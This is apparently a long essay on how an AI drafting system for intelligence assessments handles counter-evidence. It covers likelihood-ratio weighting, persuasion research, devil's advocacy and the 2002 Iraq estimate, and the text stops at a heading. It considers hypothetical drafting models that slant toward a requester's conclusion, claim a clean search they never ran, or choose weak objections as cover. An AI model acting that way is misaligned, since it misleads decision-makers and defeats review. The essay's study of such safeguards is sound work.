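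An official who dislikes the estimate might react badly to being told what most of the evidence supports. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants to test a similar worry. Messages about the scientific consensus may have irritated conservatives, but there was no evidence overall that they backfired. This is mildly reassuring for a drafter who has to report an estimate of 24% to a requester who wanted a firm yes.

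### Balanced answers written by AI

Opposing arguments can also help readers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about it after either watching two AI systems argue opposite sides or hearing from a single AI adviser. Across 448 debate sessions, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and debate did better than the single adviser.

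The results probably differ because Koehler's participants already had a perfect answer in front of them, so the comments could only mislead them, while the people judging COVID-19 claims had no such answer. If so, opposing cases help readers who lack a reliable estimate and can harm readers who have one. The minister is somewhere in between, because he has an estimate but it comes from a system that may have been biased towards the request. He needs the contrary evidence to check the estimate, and he needs to know how much of it there is so that it doesn't mislead him.

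Readers are also poor judges of an AI answer's position. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports a noticeable gap between the position an AI took and the position readers thought it had taken. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) is a large study of people's reactions to AI answers on political topics. Of the answers participants disliked, they called 45% of those written to be balanced one-sided, compared with 60% of those that argued for one side. Other complaints were that an answer gave both sides equal standing when the evidence was lopsided. An agency therefore cannot rely on readers' complaints to tell whether its counter-cases are in proportion.

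Models do not necessarily drift into false balance on their own. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who voiced doubt about established science, and none of them moved towards treating the two sides as equal. Llama's use of language asserting the consensus roughly tripled. The main source of false balance in a drafting system may therefore be the instruction to raise objections. Llama's reaction suggests a different risk, that a model will overstate a sound conclusion when responding to a sceptical official.

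### From news readers to officials

None of these experiments tested officials reading assessments. Koehler's participants earned 25 cents each for a task that took a few minutes, while a minister deciding whether to threaten a neighbouring country has good reason to read carefully and can question the people who briefed him. Koehler also avoided issues on which people already had strong opinions, and officials often have them. His participants judged how much experts agreed, whereas the minister has to judge what Country A's government is doing.

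The news studies also used topics on which the evidence clearly favoured one side, so anything that made readers less sure of that side did harm. If a draft is slanted towards the conclusion an official asked for, making the reader less sure may be an improvement. The harm from false balance therefore depends on how often the conclusions officials ask for are well founded. They probably are quite often, since people tend to ask for assessments of things they already have some reason to believe.

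The most important difference may be that the errors ran in opposite directions. In Cheikes and colleagues' experiment on the battleship explosion, participants had formed a view from the early evidence and gave contrary evidence too little weight. Koehler's participants mostly had no view to defend, and they gave opposing comments too much weight. A minister who already believes that Country A directs the raids may therefore dismiss the missing order, while one with no opinion may give too much weight to a trivial objection. No single tone will correct both errors, but a stated number might, because each minister could see from it how far to change their view. That seems likely to hold for officials as much as for anyone else.

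### When counter-evidence is material

Suppose the same official also asks whether the armed group or local bandits carried out the raids. Leaving aside one villager's report, the evidence makes it 97% probable that the group did. The villager heard the raiders speak a dialect that few of the group's members use. Analysts think there was a 40% chance of such a report if the group carried out the raids, and a 50% chance if bandits did. The likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. Multiplying the original odds of 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1, by 0.8 gives about 26 to 1, which lowers the probability that the group was responsible to about 96%.

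The villager's report is the strongest counter-evidence in that file, but it lowers the estimate by only about one point, whereas the missing order lowers the estimate for government direction from 68% to 41%. Giving each a paragraph of the same length would be false balance.

ICD 203 calls for products to acknowledge "significant" contrary information but does not define the word. One simple definition is that an item is significant if it moves the estimate into another of the directive's probability bands. By this definition, the missing order is significant because it moves government direction from "likely" to "unlikely", but the villager's report is not, because 97% and 96% are both "almost certain".

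Because the bands are uneven, this test is erratic. A likelihood ratio of about 0.78, close to the villager's, can move an estimate into another band (82% to 78%), while a ratio of about 0.37, nearly as strong as the missing order, may not (78% to 57%). A measure that doesn't depend on where the estimate started would avoid this. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which tests how models revise a scientific hypothesis as experimental results arrive, uses the change in log-odds:

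weight of evidence = log(*p* after ÷ (1 − *p* after)) − log(*p* before ÷ (1 − *p* before))

In natural logarithms, the missing order has a weight of about −1.1 and the villager's report a weight of −0.22, so the missing order counts five times as much. With two explanations, the weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With three or more, it also depends on the relative probabilities of the rival explanations.

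Small items can also add up. Suppose the file on the group holds eight independent items like the villager's report. Together they lower the estimate from 97% to 84%, which raises the chance that the conclusion is wrong from 3% to 16%. But software that removes one item at a time would find none of them material, because removing any one raises the estimate only from 84% to 87%, which is still "very likely". The software therefore also has to test removing all the contrary items together.

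Both measures can miss important evidence about an unlikely outcome with grave consequences. Suppose analysts judge it 99% probable that Country A will not answer retaliation by firing missiles at the neighbour's capital, and satellite pictures of launchers leaving their barracks then lower this to 96%. The estimate stays in the "almost certain" band, but the chance of a strike has risen from 1% to 4%. If moving people out of the capital would do 2 units of harm and a strike on a full city would do 100, moving them is worthwhile once the chance exceeds 2%, so the pictures should change the minister's decision. The log-odds measure would catch the pictures, because they cut the odds against a strike by a factor of about four, but it would miss a weaker item that raised the chance from 1.5% to 2.5%, which also crosses the 2% threshold.

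A workable test would therefore treat counter-evidence as material if any of these conditions holds:

1. Removing the strongest item, or all the contrary items together, moves the estimate into another ICD 203 band.
2. Removing the strongest item, or all the contrary items together, at least doubles the odds of the conclusion.
3. The counter-evidence makes an outcome more likely that the agency has listed in advance as grave.

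Doubling is an arbitrary threshold, and an agency could choose a stricter one. The missing order and the arrests both meet it on the Country A figures. The test should decide only how much space the counter-case gets, so immaterial counter-evidence would still get one line. The likelihoods should come from the instance that has not seen the request, because a drafter could cut an objection to one line by moving its ratio from 0.45 to 0.55. If repeated runs give ratios on both sides of the threshold, the system should treat the item as material.

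### Wording a strong case, a weak one and none

| Counter-evidence | Wording | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | *It is unlikely (24%) that Country A's government directs the raids. The congratulations, the army rifles and the informant's report would alone make it 68%. But analysts found no order in 18 months of intercepts, which lowers the estimate to 41%, and border police have arrested some of the group's fighters, which lowers it to 24%.* | 68% to 24%: from odds of about 2 to 1 in favour to about 3 to 1 against |
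| Weak | *It is almost certain (96%) that the group carried out the raids. The strongest evidence against this is weak: one villager heard a dialect that few of the group's members use. Without that report the estimate would be 97%.* | 97% to 96%: from about 32 to 1 to about 26 to 1 |
| None | *It is almost certain (97%) that the group carried out the raids. The search found no report that makes this less likely, and no expected evidence that is missing.* | None |

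The minister can see from each version that the headline already includes the counter-evidence, so he should be less likely to count it twice, but none of the versions has been tested on readers. A drafter who avoided numbers might write *Some evidence, however, suggests that bandits were responsible.* The drafter could use the same sentence, with a different subject, for the missing order, so the minister could not tell a ratio of 0.8 from one of 0.33.

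The drafter should also avoid saying that analysts "cannot rule out" an alternative. ICD 203 allows no likelihood of 0% or 100%, so the phrase is true of every judgement an agency makes, but readers take it as a sign of real doubt. In 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, replaced its website's clear statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one saying that studies "have not ruled out the possibility". Researchers then showed 2,989 American adults the old text, the new text or neither, and those who read the new text judged vaccines riskier, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. The new text also included a claim that health authorities had ignored studies, so the phrase may not account for the whole effect. The University of Copenhagen (2026), which had researchers on the study, describes the change as a shift from reflecting scientific consensus to highlighting uncertainty.

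### When the search finds nothing

If a system may report that it found no counter-evidence, that report can serve as an excuse for a slanted draft. Suppose the system searches the files on Country A only for reports that its government directs the raids. It finds the congratulations, the rifles and the informant's report, puts the probability that the government directs the raids at 68%, and adds that it found no serious counter-evidence. The statement is accurate, but the system never looked for any. The word "serious" makes this worse because it lets the drafter dismiss an item without naming it. Even *The search found no report against this* would be true of a file whose strongest counter-evidence is that it contains no order for the raids, so the statement has to cover missing evidence as well.

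The value of a line reporting that no counter-evidence was found depends on how good the search is. Suppose 40% of files hold material counter-evidence. If the search finds it 80% of the time when it is there, a report of finding nothing lowers the chance that the file holds any from 40% to about 12%. If the search finds it only 20% of the time, an identical report lowers the chance only to about 35%.

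In *MABPD* (2026), several AI agents debate whether a news article is biased. An agent that claims bias without citing evidence gets no weight, while one that claims neutrality without citing evidence keeps a factor of 0.6, on the reasoning that a thorough search that finds nothing is itself informative. That is true of a thorough search, but a careless one gets the same factor unless the agent's own confidence reflects the difference. A system that drafted assessments under the same rule would give credit for finding no objections, even though it might not have searched carefully.

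A record of the search should therefore back every such line, and it should contain:

- each explanation the system searched for, and the terms it used;
- the collections and dates it covered, and any files it could not open;
- the evidence it would expect to find if each explanation were true, and which of that evidence is missing;
- the item that came closest to counting against the conclusion, with its likelihood ratio.

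In the slanted draft, the record would show a single search for the requested conclusion and no check for missing orders, so a reviewer could see the fault in a minute. The entry for files the system could not open covers unintentional gaps in the search. If the system lacks clearance for the listening service's intercepts, it cannot know whether they contain an order, and the line on the page should state that it did not search them.

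Naming the closest item is probably the most useful requirement. A drafter can copy out a list of search terms without having searched properly, but it has to open the files to name an item and defend its ratio. A reviewer who disagrees with the ratio can change it and recalculate. ICD 203 warns against boilerplate when a product explains whether a judgement has changed, and the same warning applies here. If assessment after assessment gives the same vague remark about incomplete reporting as its closest item, the system has probably stopped searching.

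## Answering the counter-evidence, and the risk that it serves as cover

Once an assessment includes the counter-case, the drafter has to decide whether to reply to it. If the defence minister reads that analysts found no order in 18 months of intercepts, the next sentence could explain why the judgement stands anyway, or the drafter could leave the point unanswered. A reply looks like the more responsible choice because good analysts deal with objections, but research on persuasion suggests that it also makes a one-sided argument more convincing, whether or not the argument is right.

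### What the persuasion studies found

Researchers call a text that argues for a position and mentions arguments against it a two-sided message. It is refutational if it answers those arguments and non-refutational if it only mentions them. In a typical experiment, some people read a one-sided text, others read a two-sided version, and the researchers compare how far each group agrees with the position. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, pooled such experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis and repeats the results in *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Refutational messages persuaded people more than one-sided ones across 42 studies (average correlation .08), while non-refutational messages persuaded them less across 65 studies (average correlation −.05).

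If half of all readers end up agreeing with a text, a correlation of .08 means that about 54% of those who read the refutational version agree, against 46% of those who read the one-sided version. A correlation of −.05 means that 47.5% of those who read a version with an unanswered objection agree, against 52.5% for the one-sided version. This loss appears on topics other than advertising, which are the ones closer to an intelligence assessment. Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis also found refutational text the most persuasive, one-sided text second, and text with unanswered objections the least. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) had already found the same order across 17 messages.

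The effect varies a good deal from study to study. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the same 107 studies, with 20,111 participants, and found an average difference between two-sided and one-sided messages of almost exactly zero (−.002), because the gain from answering objections and the loss from leaving them unanswered cancel out. They also calculated that the result of the next similar study should fall between −.277 and .273 95 times in 100. On the scale used above, the two-sided text might win over 36% of its readers against 64% for the one-sided text, or the reverse. Looking only at a particular kind of message or audience seldom narrows the range enough to help. Of the 93 such results they calculated, across many choices of message design, 90 had a range that included both gains and losses. So a drafter can't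 count on a reply making any given page more convincing, although on average it does.

Only two of the 30 design choices examined had a range entirely above zero, and one of them was the amount of evidence. Across 31 studies, texts with more evidence for their position were more persuasive, with a correlation of .225. An official who wants a convincing page therefore gains more, and more reliably, by adding supporting reports than by handling objections well. This makes it more important to group reports with a common origin, since a minister might mistake three versions of one informant's story for three pieces of evidence.

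Two recent papers report mixed results. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues showed 543 Chinese adults a false claim that pregnant women should not have flu vaccinations, followed by a correction. Belief that the vaccine is safe averaged 5.34 out of 7 after a correction that gave only evidence of safety, and 5.65 after one that first acknowledged common worries and then refuted them. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people whose beliefs about homeopathy conflicted with the scientific consensus. Overall, texts that presented the consensus together with isolated findings on the readers' side changed beliefs no more than one-sided texts did. A minister who is sure that Country A directs the raids is in a similar position when he reads an estimate of 24%, so the drafter shouldn't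 expect him to accept it more readily because the page also lists the evidence on his side.

All of these studies judge a text by how far it moves readers towards its own position. That is reasonable when the position is that a vaccine is safe, and some researchers now propose two-sided messages as a tool against misinformation (*Using two-sided messages to combat misinformation*, 2025). It is the wrong measure for an assessment whose conclusion an official chose in advance. If the system attaches the missing order and then explains it away, the official's page may become more convincing than if it had left the order out. If the system leaves the objection unanswered under a headline of 68%, the page contradicts itself without telling the minister which part to believe.

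### Why an answered objection persuades

One proposed explanation is that a writer who brings up evidence against her own view seems honest and well informed, so readers trust the rest of what she writes. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. Xu and colleagues found that people who read the two-sided correction rated its arguments as more persuasive, and that this statistically accounted for most of their greater belief. But asking people whether an argument convinced them is close to asking whether they believe its conclusion. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) tested trust directly. In its experiments, two speakers argued over which of two charities deserved a donation, and the second speaker either restated the first one's argument accurately or ignored it. Readers trusted the second speaker about equally in both cases.

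Another explanation is that a reply answers objections that readers would have raised themselves. Someone reading an advertisement for a cheap car already suspects that it is unreliable, and has less to object to if the advertisement addresses that suspicion. This probably applies only in part to intelligence. The minister cannot think of the missing order himself, because he has never seen the intercepts. If the page gives him both the objection and the reply, both come from a system that may favour one side, and he has no independent idea of how strong the objection was before the drafter dealt with it.

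The third explanation is inoculation, named by analogy with vaccines. In one early test of the idea, the psychologist William McGuire (1961) compared two kinds of 600-word text meant to protect a belief from later attack. Supportive texts gave reasons for the belief, and refutational texts raised arguments against it and answered them. According to *Immunizing with information*, which summarises the theory, an inoculation message contains a weakened version of an opposing argument. The argument is too weak to change readers' minds but strong enough to make them practise arguing back, including against points the message never raised.

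Inoculation matters because ministers usually read more on a subject after an assessment. Suppose the page mentions the missing order and adds that Country A's officials probably use couriers. Two months later, an analyst tells the minister that the listening service has still found no order. The minister already has a reply, and he may also use it to dismiss other gaps in the evidence, such as the lack of payments from the interior ministry to the group. He would have been more open to the analyst's report if the page had omitted the missing order. A bad answer to an objection can therefore do lasting harm, which a study that questions readers right after they read a text would not detect.

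### How persuasive model-written argument is

A language model can produce a plausible reply to almost any objection, and it is good at making people believe it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted during the quiz with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

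| | Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong | Correct answers overall, if the persuader is right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 71.5% |
| Paid human persuader | 85.1% | 35.4% | 74.9% |

The last column follows from the other two, because with only two answers, anyone who rejected the persuader's wrong answer chose the right one. Claude was more persuasive than people in both directions, but its advantage was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer (10.3 percentage points against 3.5). On these figures, Claude leaves readers better informed than a human persuader does only if it argues for the right answer at least about three-quarters of the time. The conclusions that officials ask for may not be right that often. Chatting about quiz questions is very different from reading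 an intelligence assessment, so the exact threshold means little, but the same reasoning suggests that making a draft more persuasive improves it only if its conclusions are usually sound.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude persuaded people because it expressed more conviction than human persuaders did. That would be a particular fault in a reply to counter-evidence, where a confident sentence can hide a guess. Claude's persuasiveness declined as the quiz went on, unlike that of the human persuaders, and Liu and colleagues link this to quiz takers finding out that it was unreliable. Ministers won't often have that protection, because they may wait years to learn whether an assessment was right, if they ever do.

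Newer models are not necessarily more persuasive. Liu and colleagues cite 2024 research in which each generation of models persuaded people better than the last, but *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) cites other work in which larger models did not always have stronger effects. The same 2026 survey describes evidence that model-written propaganda can be as persuasive as human-written propaganda, and that biased models can shift users' opinions even when nobody designed them to persuade. The second finding is more relevant here, because a drafting system that leans towards the request could make a minister more certain of a wrong conclusion even if everyone who built and used it meant well.

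### Counter-evidence as cover

Rhetorical cover is counter-evidence that makes a slanted text look fair, or its authors look blameless, without changing what readers believe. The simplest way to produce it is to choose an objection that is easy to answer. Suppose Country A's president has publicly denied any involvement in the raids. A drafter could write: *Country A's president denies that his government directs the raids, but he would deny it whether or not it were true.* The reply is correct, and it means the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no use to the minister as evidence. But the page now contains an objection and a sound rebuttal, and it does not mention the missing order. A model that tends to choose weak objections could write this page without anyone asking it to.

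A weak objection may even make the conclusion more persuasive. In *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012) found in four studies that people could like a product more when its description included a small drawback, if they put little effort into reading and the drawback came after the good points. Officials may not judge governments as shoppers judge products, but a hurried minister who reads three strong reports and then a trivial objection at the foot of the page meets both conditions. O'Keefe's review offers a more hopeful finding, that strong arguments have a greater advantage over weak ones when readers scrutinise a text closely. Someone who reads the whole page carefully would be more likely to notice that the president's denial is worthless as evidence.

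A drafter can also weaken a strong objection by misstating it. *No order has come to light for some of the raids* is a much milder point than 18 months of intercepts without a single order. In two of Younis's three experiments, when the second speaker misstated her opponent's argument, readers rated her about 0.4 points out of 7 less trustworthy and about 0.7 points less reasonable. But in the third, readers found her just as persuasive as when she restated the argument fairly. Younis's readers could also see the opponent's own words. The minister doesn't have the intercepts, so he could not notice the distortion, and the drafter might not even lose his trust.

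Software can largely prevent both tricks by choosing the item and printing its description from the matrix. The instance that has not seen the request would write that description when it estimates the likelihoods, and the drafting instance could not replace the item or reword its description.

The second kind of cover protects the people behind an assessment. Suppose the page has a headline of 68% for government direction and a paragraph on the missing order that the headline ignores. If Country A's government turns out to have directed the raids, the agency can point to the headline. If not, it can point to the paragraph, and the official who commissioned the page can add that the minister had fair warning. The agency can hardly be wrong, and nobody has any reason to learn from the result. A text that includes dissents, such as the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, gives its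 writers some of the same protection. A single estimate that takes the missing order into account removes most of this protection, because it commits the agency to 24%, which anyone can compare with events.

Giving a warning may also make people less restrained. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with advisers who helped other people guess the value of the coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the other person guessed high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they inflated their advice more than when they could keep it secret, and the people they advised did not discount it enough to compensate. The advisers may have felt that disclosure left them free to exaggerate, or they may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Either motive could affect an official who knows that every assessment carries a counter-case. He might ask for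 a bolder headline than he would have dared to before, on the grounds that the minister will see the other side anyway.

The comparison is imperfect, because people who were told of the incentive learned only that they should distrust the advice, whereas a counter-case gives the minister evidence to correct it. But the risk is easy to check. The agency can compare how often requests name a conclusion before and after it introduces the default. It can also run the same request with and without a note that a counter-case will follow, to see whether the note makes the drafting instance's main text more confident. If it does, the agency should finalise the main judgement before the drafting instance is told that there will be a counter-case.

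### The objector whom everyone learns to ignore

A counter-case on every assessment resembles a standing devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against whatever the group believes. Israeli military intelligence set up an office to do this after the surprise attack of October 1973. The office still existed in October 2023, when Hamas surprised the same service, so an organisation can employ a permanent objector and still hold on to a mistaken belief. This one failure does not show that the office was useless, since nobody knows how many errors it had prevented.

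Psychologists have some evidence about why. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment in which she compared sincere dissent with role play. Each participant considered a compensation case with other people whose arguments the researchers had written beforehand. She learned that two of them shared her preference for a low payment, while a third either agreed or argued for a high one. In some groups the dissenter seemed to believe his arguments, and in others he made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. Afterwards each participant listed her thoughts about the case. The role-played dissent mostly prompted people to think of further support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent made them think more widely. In a later experiment, Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups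 with a sincere dissenter also produced better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, whether or not the others knew what the advocate really thought.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They formed groups of three whose members either all favoured the same option or disagreed, and asked some groups to use devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop people from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. Much of the difference seemed to come from confidence, presumably because people feel less sure of themselves when they know that a colleague truly disagrees.

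Nemeth's result is awkward for the earlier proposal to include a line on the page telling readers that the system looks for counter-evidence to every judgement. The line reduces the risk that a trivial objection will alarm the minister. But it also tells him that the objection is routine, and in Nemeth's experiment that knowledge alone made an identical argument less useful. The simplest solution is to print the line only beside immaterial counter-evidence, such as the villager's report of an unusual dialect. The line is unnecessary beside the missing order, because the estimate already shows how much that item counts.

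A counter-case is also less like role play when it has changed the estimate. A devil's advocate argues for a conclusion that nobody necessarily holds, and Nemeth's participants could tell that theirs was only performing a task. If the instance that has not seen the request puts direction at 24%, largely because of the missing order, the objection is part of the system's actual judgement. A minister who sees the estimate fall from 68% to 24% has much better reason to think that the agency means it. He can also challenge the likelihoods behind the estimate. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth objects to role play partly because nobody can argue with a person who is pretending.

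Readers will stop paying attention to objections that are nearly always trivial, however they are worded. People in Liu and colleagues' experiment relied on the model less as they learned how often it misled them, and officials would probably rely less on a system that kept raising trivial objections. This is another reason to keep immaterial counter-evidence to one line.

### Three versions of the missing order

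The drafting system could handle the missing order in three ways. In the first version it answers the objection and keeps the headline that the official requested:

*It is likely (68%) that Country A's government directs the raids. Analysts found no order in 18 months of intercepts, but officials probably send their orders by courier, so this does not affect the judgement.*

The explanation is possible, and the minister will probably find it convincing, but the system has cited no evidence for it. The .20 likelihood of finding no order if the government directs the raids assumes that officials give orders over lines the listening service can hear. Suppose the likelihood would be .95 if they used couriers. The system says they "probably" did, which under ICD 203 means a chance of at least 55%. At 55%, the combined likelihood is .45 × .20 + .55 × .95, or about .61. That is almost the same as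 the .60 for a government that merely tolerates the raids, so the missing order no longer helps distinguish directing the raids from tolerating them, and the estimate stays at 68%. Even the lowest probability that "probably" can mean is therefore enough to cancel the objection.

The explanation also conflicts with the official's own evidence. His first supporting item is an intercepted message in which an official congratulates the group on a raid, so at least one official used a line the listening service could hear. The explanation also accounts only for the missing order. With the arrests included, the probability of direction reaches only 49%, even if couriers are 55% likely.

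In the second version the system mentions the objection and leaves it unanswered:

*It is likely (68%) that Country A's government directs the raids. Analysts found no order in 18 months of intercepts.*

Leaving out the reply is more honest, since nothing on the page explains the evidence away. But the minister can't tell whether the 68% already allows for the missing order. If he assumes it does, he will be far too confident. If he assumes it doesn't, he has to work out the correction himself, and the participants in Cheikes and colleagues' experiment were bad at giving contrary evidence its proper weight. The headline is more at fault than the missing reply. If the system puts 24% in the headline instead, the minister can see how far the missing order has already changed the judgement, and the objection needs no further answer.

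The third version is for cases where somebody has real evidence that an objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose the files also hold a report from a clerk in Country A's interior ministry that operational orders go by courier. Allowing for his middling reliability and for the intercepted congratulations, the instance that has not seen the request puts the chance of this at 40%. The likelihood of finding no order under direction becomes .60 × .20 + .40 × .95, which is .50. If the other figures stay the same, and the clerk's report would be equally likely under all three explanations, the probability of direction on the whole file rises from 24% to 44%:

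*It is unlikely (44%) that Country A's government directs the raids. The congratulations, the army rifles and the informant's report would alone make it 68%. But border police have arrested some of the group's fighters, and analysts found no order in 18 months of intercepts. The missing order counts for less than it might, because a ministry clerk of middling reliability reports that orders go by courier (report 117). Without his report the estimate would be 24%.*

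Here the assessment states how much the answer changes the estimate, so a reader who distrusts the clerk knows which figure to use instead. The arrests are now the strongest counter-evidence, because removing them would raise the estimate from 44% to 63%, while removing the missing order would raise it only to 49%. Under the default, a drafter who answers one objection well still has to attach the next strongest item.

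### Who may answer, and what the answer must cite

The first version is the most persuasive of the three and the least accurate, so the default should forbid it. A rule that does so, while still allowing good answers, could run as follows:

1. The drafting instance may not answer the counter-evidence, because it has seen the request.
2. Anyone else, including the requester, may propose an answer. It must cite a report or a record of a search, and name the likelihood that it would change.
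3. The instance that has not seen the request searches for evidence against the answer and then sets the new likelihood.
4. Software recalculates the estimate and ranks the evidence again.
5. The page keeps the answered item, names the person or office that proposed the answer, and gives the estimate with and without it.

One objection is that analysts know things that no report contains. An analyst who has followed Country A for 20 years may be sure that its officials distrust telephones but have no document to cite. The rule should keep that knowledge but require the analyst to attach a name and a probability to it. The page could then read: *The Country A desk considers it 40% likely, from long experience, that orders go by courier.* The minister can ask the desk why, whereas he wouldn't know whom to ask about a sentence that begins "officials probably". If the agency later learns how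 the orders travelled, it can also compare the desk's estimate with what happened.

Requiring a citation also has a drawback. In O'Keefe's review, texts that named their sources were slightly more persuasive than texts that did not, with a correlation of about .07 across 13 studies. The texts in those studies mostly cited sources that looked good, and the few studies that tested poor sources had inconsistent results. A reference to report 117 may therefore make an answer look stronger than the clerk's reliability justifies. The page should give the source's rating along with the report number, as the third version does in words.

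Printing how much an objection changes the estimate lessens the worry that readers will overreact to weak objections if the drafter can't reply. The villager's report moves the estimate by one point, so the minister can see that it hardly matters, and a rebuttal would make it seem more important.

The rule must also apply to supporting evidence, or it will introduce a new bias. Officials have good reason to look for innocent explanations of the missing order, but no reason to ask whether the informant invented a government order to earn his fee. Even if each answer to a contrary item is sound, the estimate will drift towards the requested conclusion if nobody examines the supporting evidence as hard. If the system accepts the clerk's report but a reviewer then finds that the informant deserves only a C3 rating, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 instead of 2.5, the probability of direction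 falls from 44% to 30%. So whenever someone proposes an answer to a contrary item, the system should also look for weaknesses in the strongest supporting item and show on the page what it found.

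## Placing the counter-evidence where a busy reader will see it

The calculations for Country A assume that the minister reads the whole page and takes it in. In practice, ministers skim, ask an aide for the gist or listen to a briefer. Even a counter-case that gives the missing order its proper weight doesn't help a minister who stops before reaching it. The default therefore also has to specify where the counter-case goes and how long it can be.

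### How length puts readers off

Todd Rogers, a professor of public policy at Harvard, and Jessica Lasky-Fink emailed 7,002 US school board members and asked them to complete a survey. Half received 127 words and half received 49, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Writing for Busy Readers*. The short email was the long one with five sentences cut from the middle. Behavioral Scientist's *When Writing for Busy Readers, Less Is More* reports a response rate of 4.8% for the short email and 2.7% for the long one, or roughly 168 people against 95. Writers seem to judge this poorly, since 67% of 148 people asked to predict the result expected the longer email to do better, according to the Harvard Kennedy School account.

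This is thin evidence for intelligence work. The five sentences offered thanks and sympathy, so the experiment shows the effect of padding more than that of added information. It also counted responses and did not test what anyone understood. A minister deciding whether to threaten a neighbouring country has more reason to read on than a school board member doing a stranger a favour. A follow-up study may be more relevant. MediaPost's *The Long And The Short Of It* reports that 29% of the people who saw the short email expected the survey to take less than five minutes, compared with 15% of those who saw the long one. The survey was the same, so people apparently judged how long it would take by the length of the email. Three paragraphs of objections under a headline might likewise make a minister put the whole assessment aside.

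### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

Officials rarely explain in public how they read intelligence. The October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons is an exception, because the war that followed led journalists and senators to ask who had read what.

That September, senators on the Intelligence Committee asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, for a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement on a subject. Such estimates commonly take months. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the agencies produced this one in weeks because Congress was about to vote on war. *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) ran to 92 pages. Its first judgement was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade.

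The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed about the nuclear programme. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but it saw no "compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive programme. Most agencies relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they took for parts for uranium centrifuges. INR thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, citing the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis had tested them, and how little they had done to hide the purchases. The estimate's main judgement turned out to be wrong.

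The estimate contained at least four dissents, some much closer than others to the claims they disputed. That month the CIA also published a public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which treated the four quite differently.

| Dissent | Place in the classified estimate | What the public paper kept |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department: the tubes are probably not for the nuclear programme | In brackets, directly after the claim | "Some believe" the tubes are for conventional weapons |
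| Air Force: Iraq's drones are not mainly for chemical or biological attack | A bullet point in the opening summary, a few lines below the claim | "Most analysts" believe the drones are for biological attack |
| INR: no compelling case for a comprehensive nuclear programme | A pointer in the first paragraph, with the full text at the end of the opening summary | "Most analysts" think Iraq is rebuilding its programme |
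| INR: claims that Iraq sought uranium in Africa are "highly dubious" | In an annex on page 84, 60 pages after the claim | Neither the claim nor the dissent |

The estimate was open to every member of Congress, but few read it. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond a five-page summary, according to the aides who guarded the document. When The Hill asked senators three years later, 22 replied that they had read it all. In *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, written for FactCheck.org, Jackson suspects that this number is inflated, since senators would be embarrassed to admit they hadn't read it. No record exists to settle the question, but *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, in The Hill, quotes a former congressional intelligence aide as saying that the true number was certainly below ten. By any of these counts, most senators never reached page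 84.

Senators who read only the five-page summary may still have seen INR's main dissent. The summary was probably the estimate's opening list of key judgements, which included the full text of INR's objection to the nuclear judgement. If so, they would have missed the dissent on uranium. Some senators relied on briefings instead of the full text. John Kerry told The Hill that he had read the summary but not the full report, because he had heard it "straight" from senior officials in person.

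Senators who read the full estimate still voted differently on the war. Bob Graham and Patrick Leahy both said that what they read led them to vote against it. Joseph Biden told The Hill that he had read the estimate, and he voted for war. Pat Roberts read it and came away believing that Iraq had the weapons. Senators who already had doubts were probably more willing to read all 92 pages, so we can't tell from the votes how much difference the reading made.

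### What the president read

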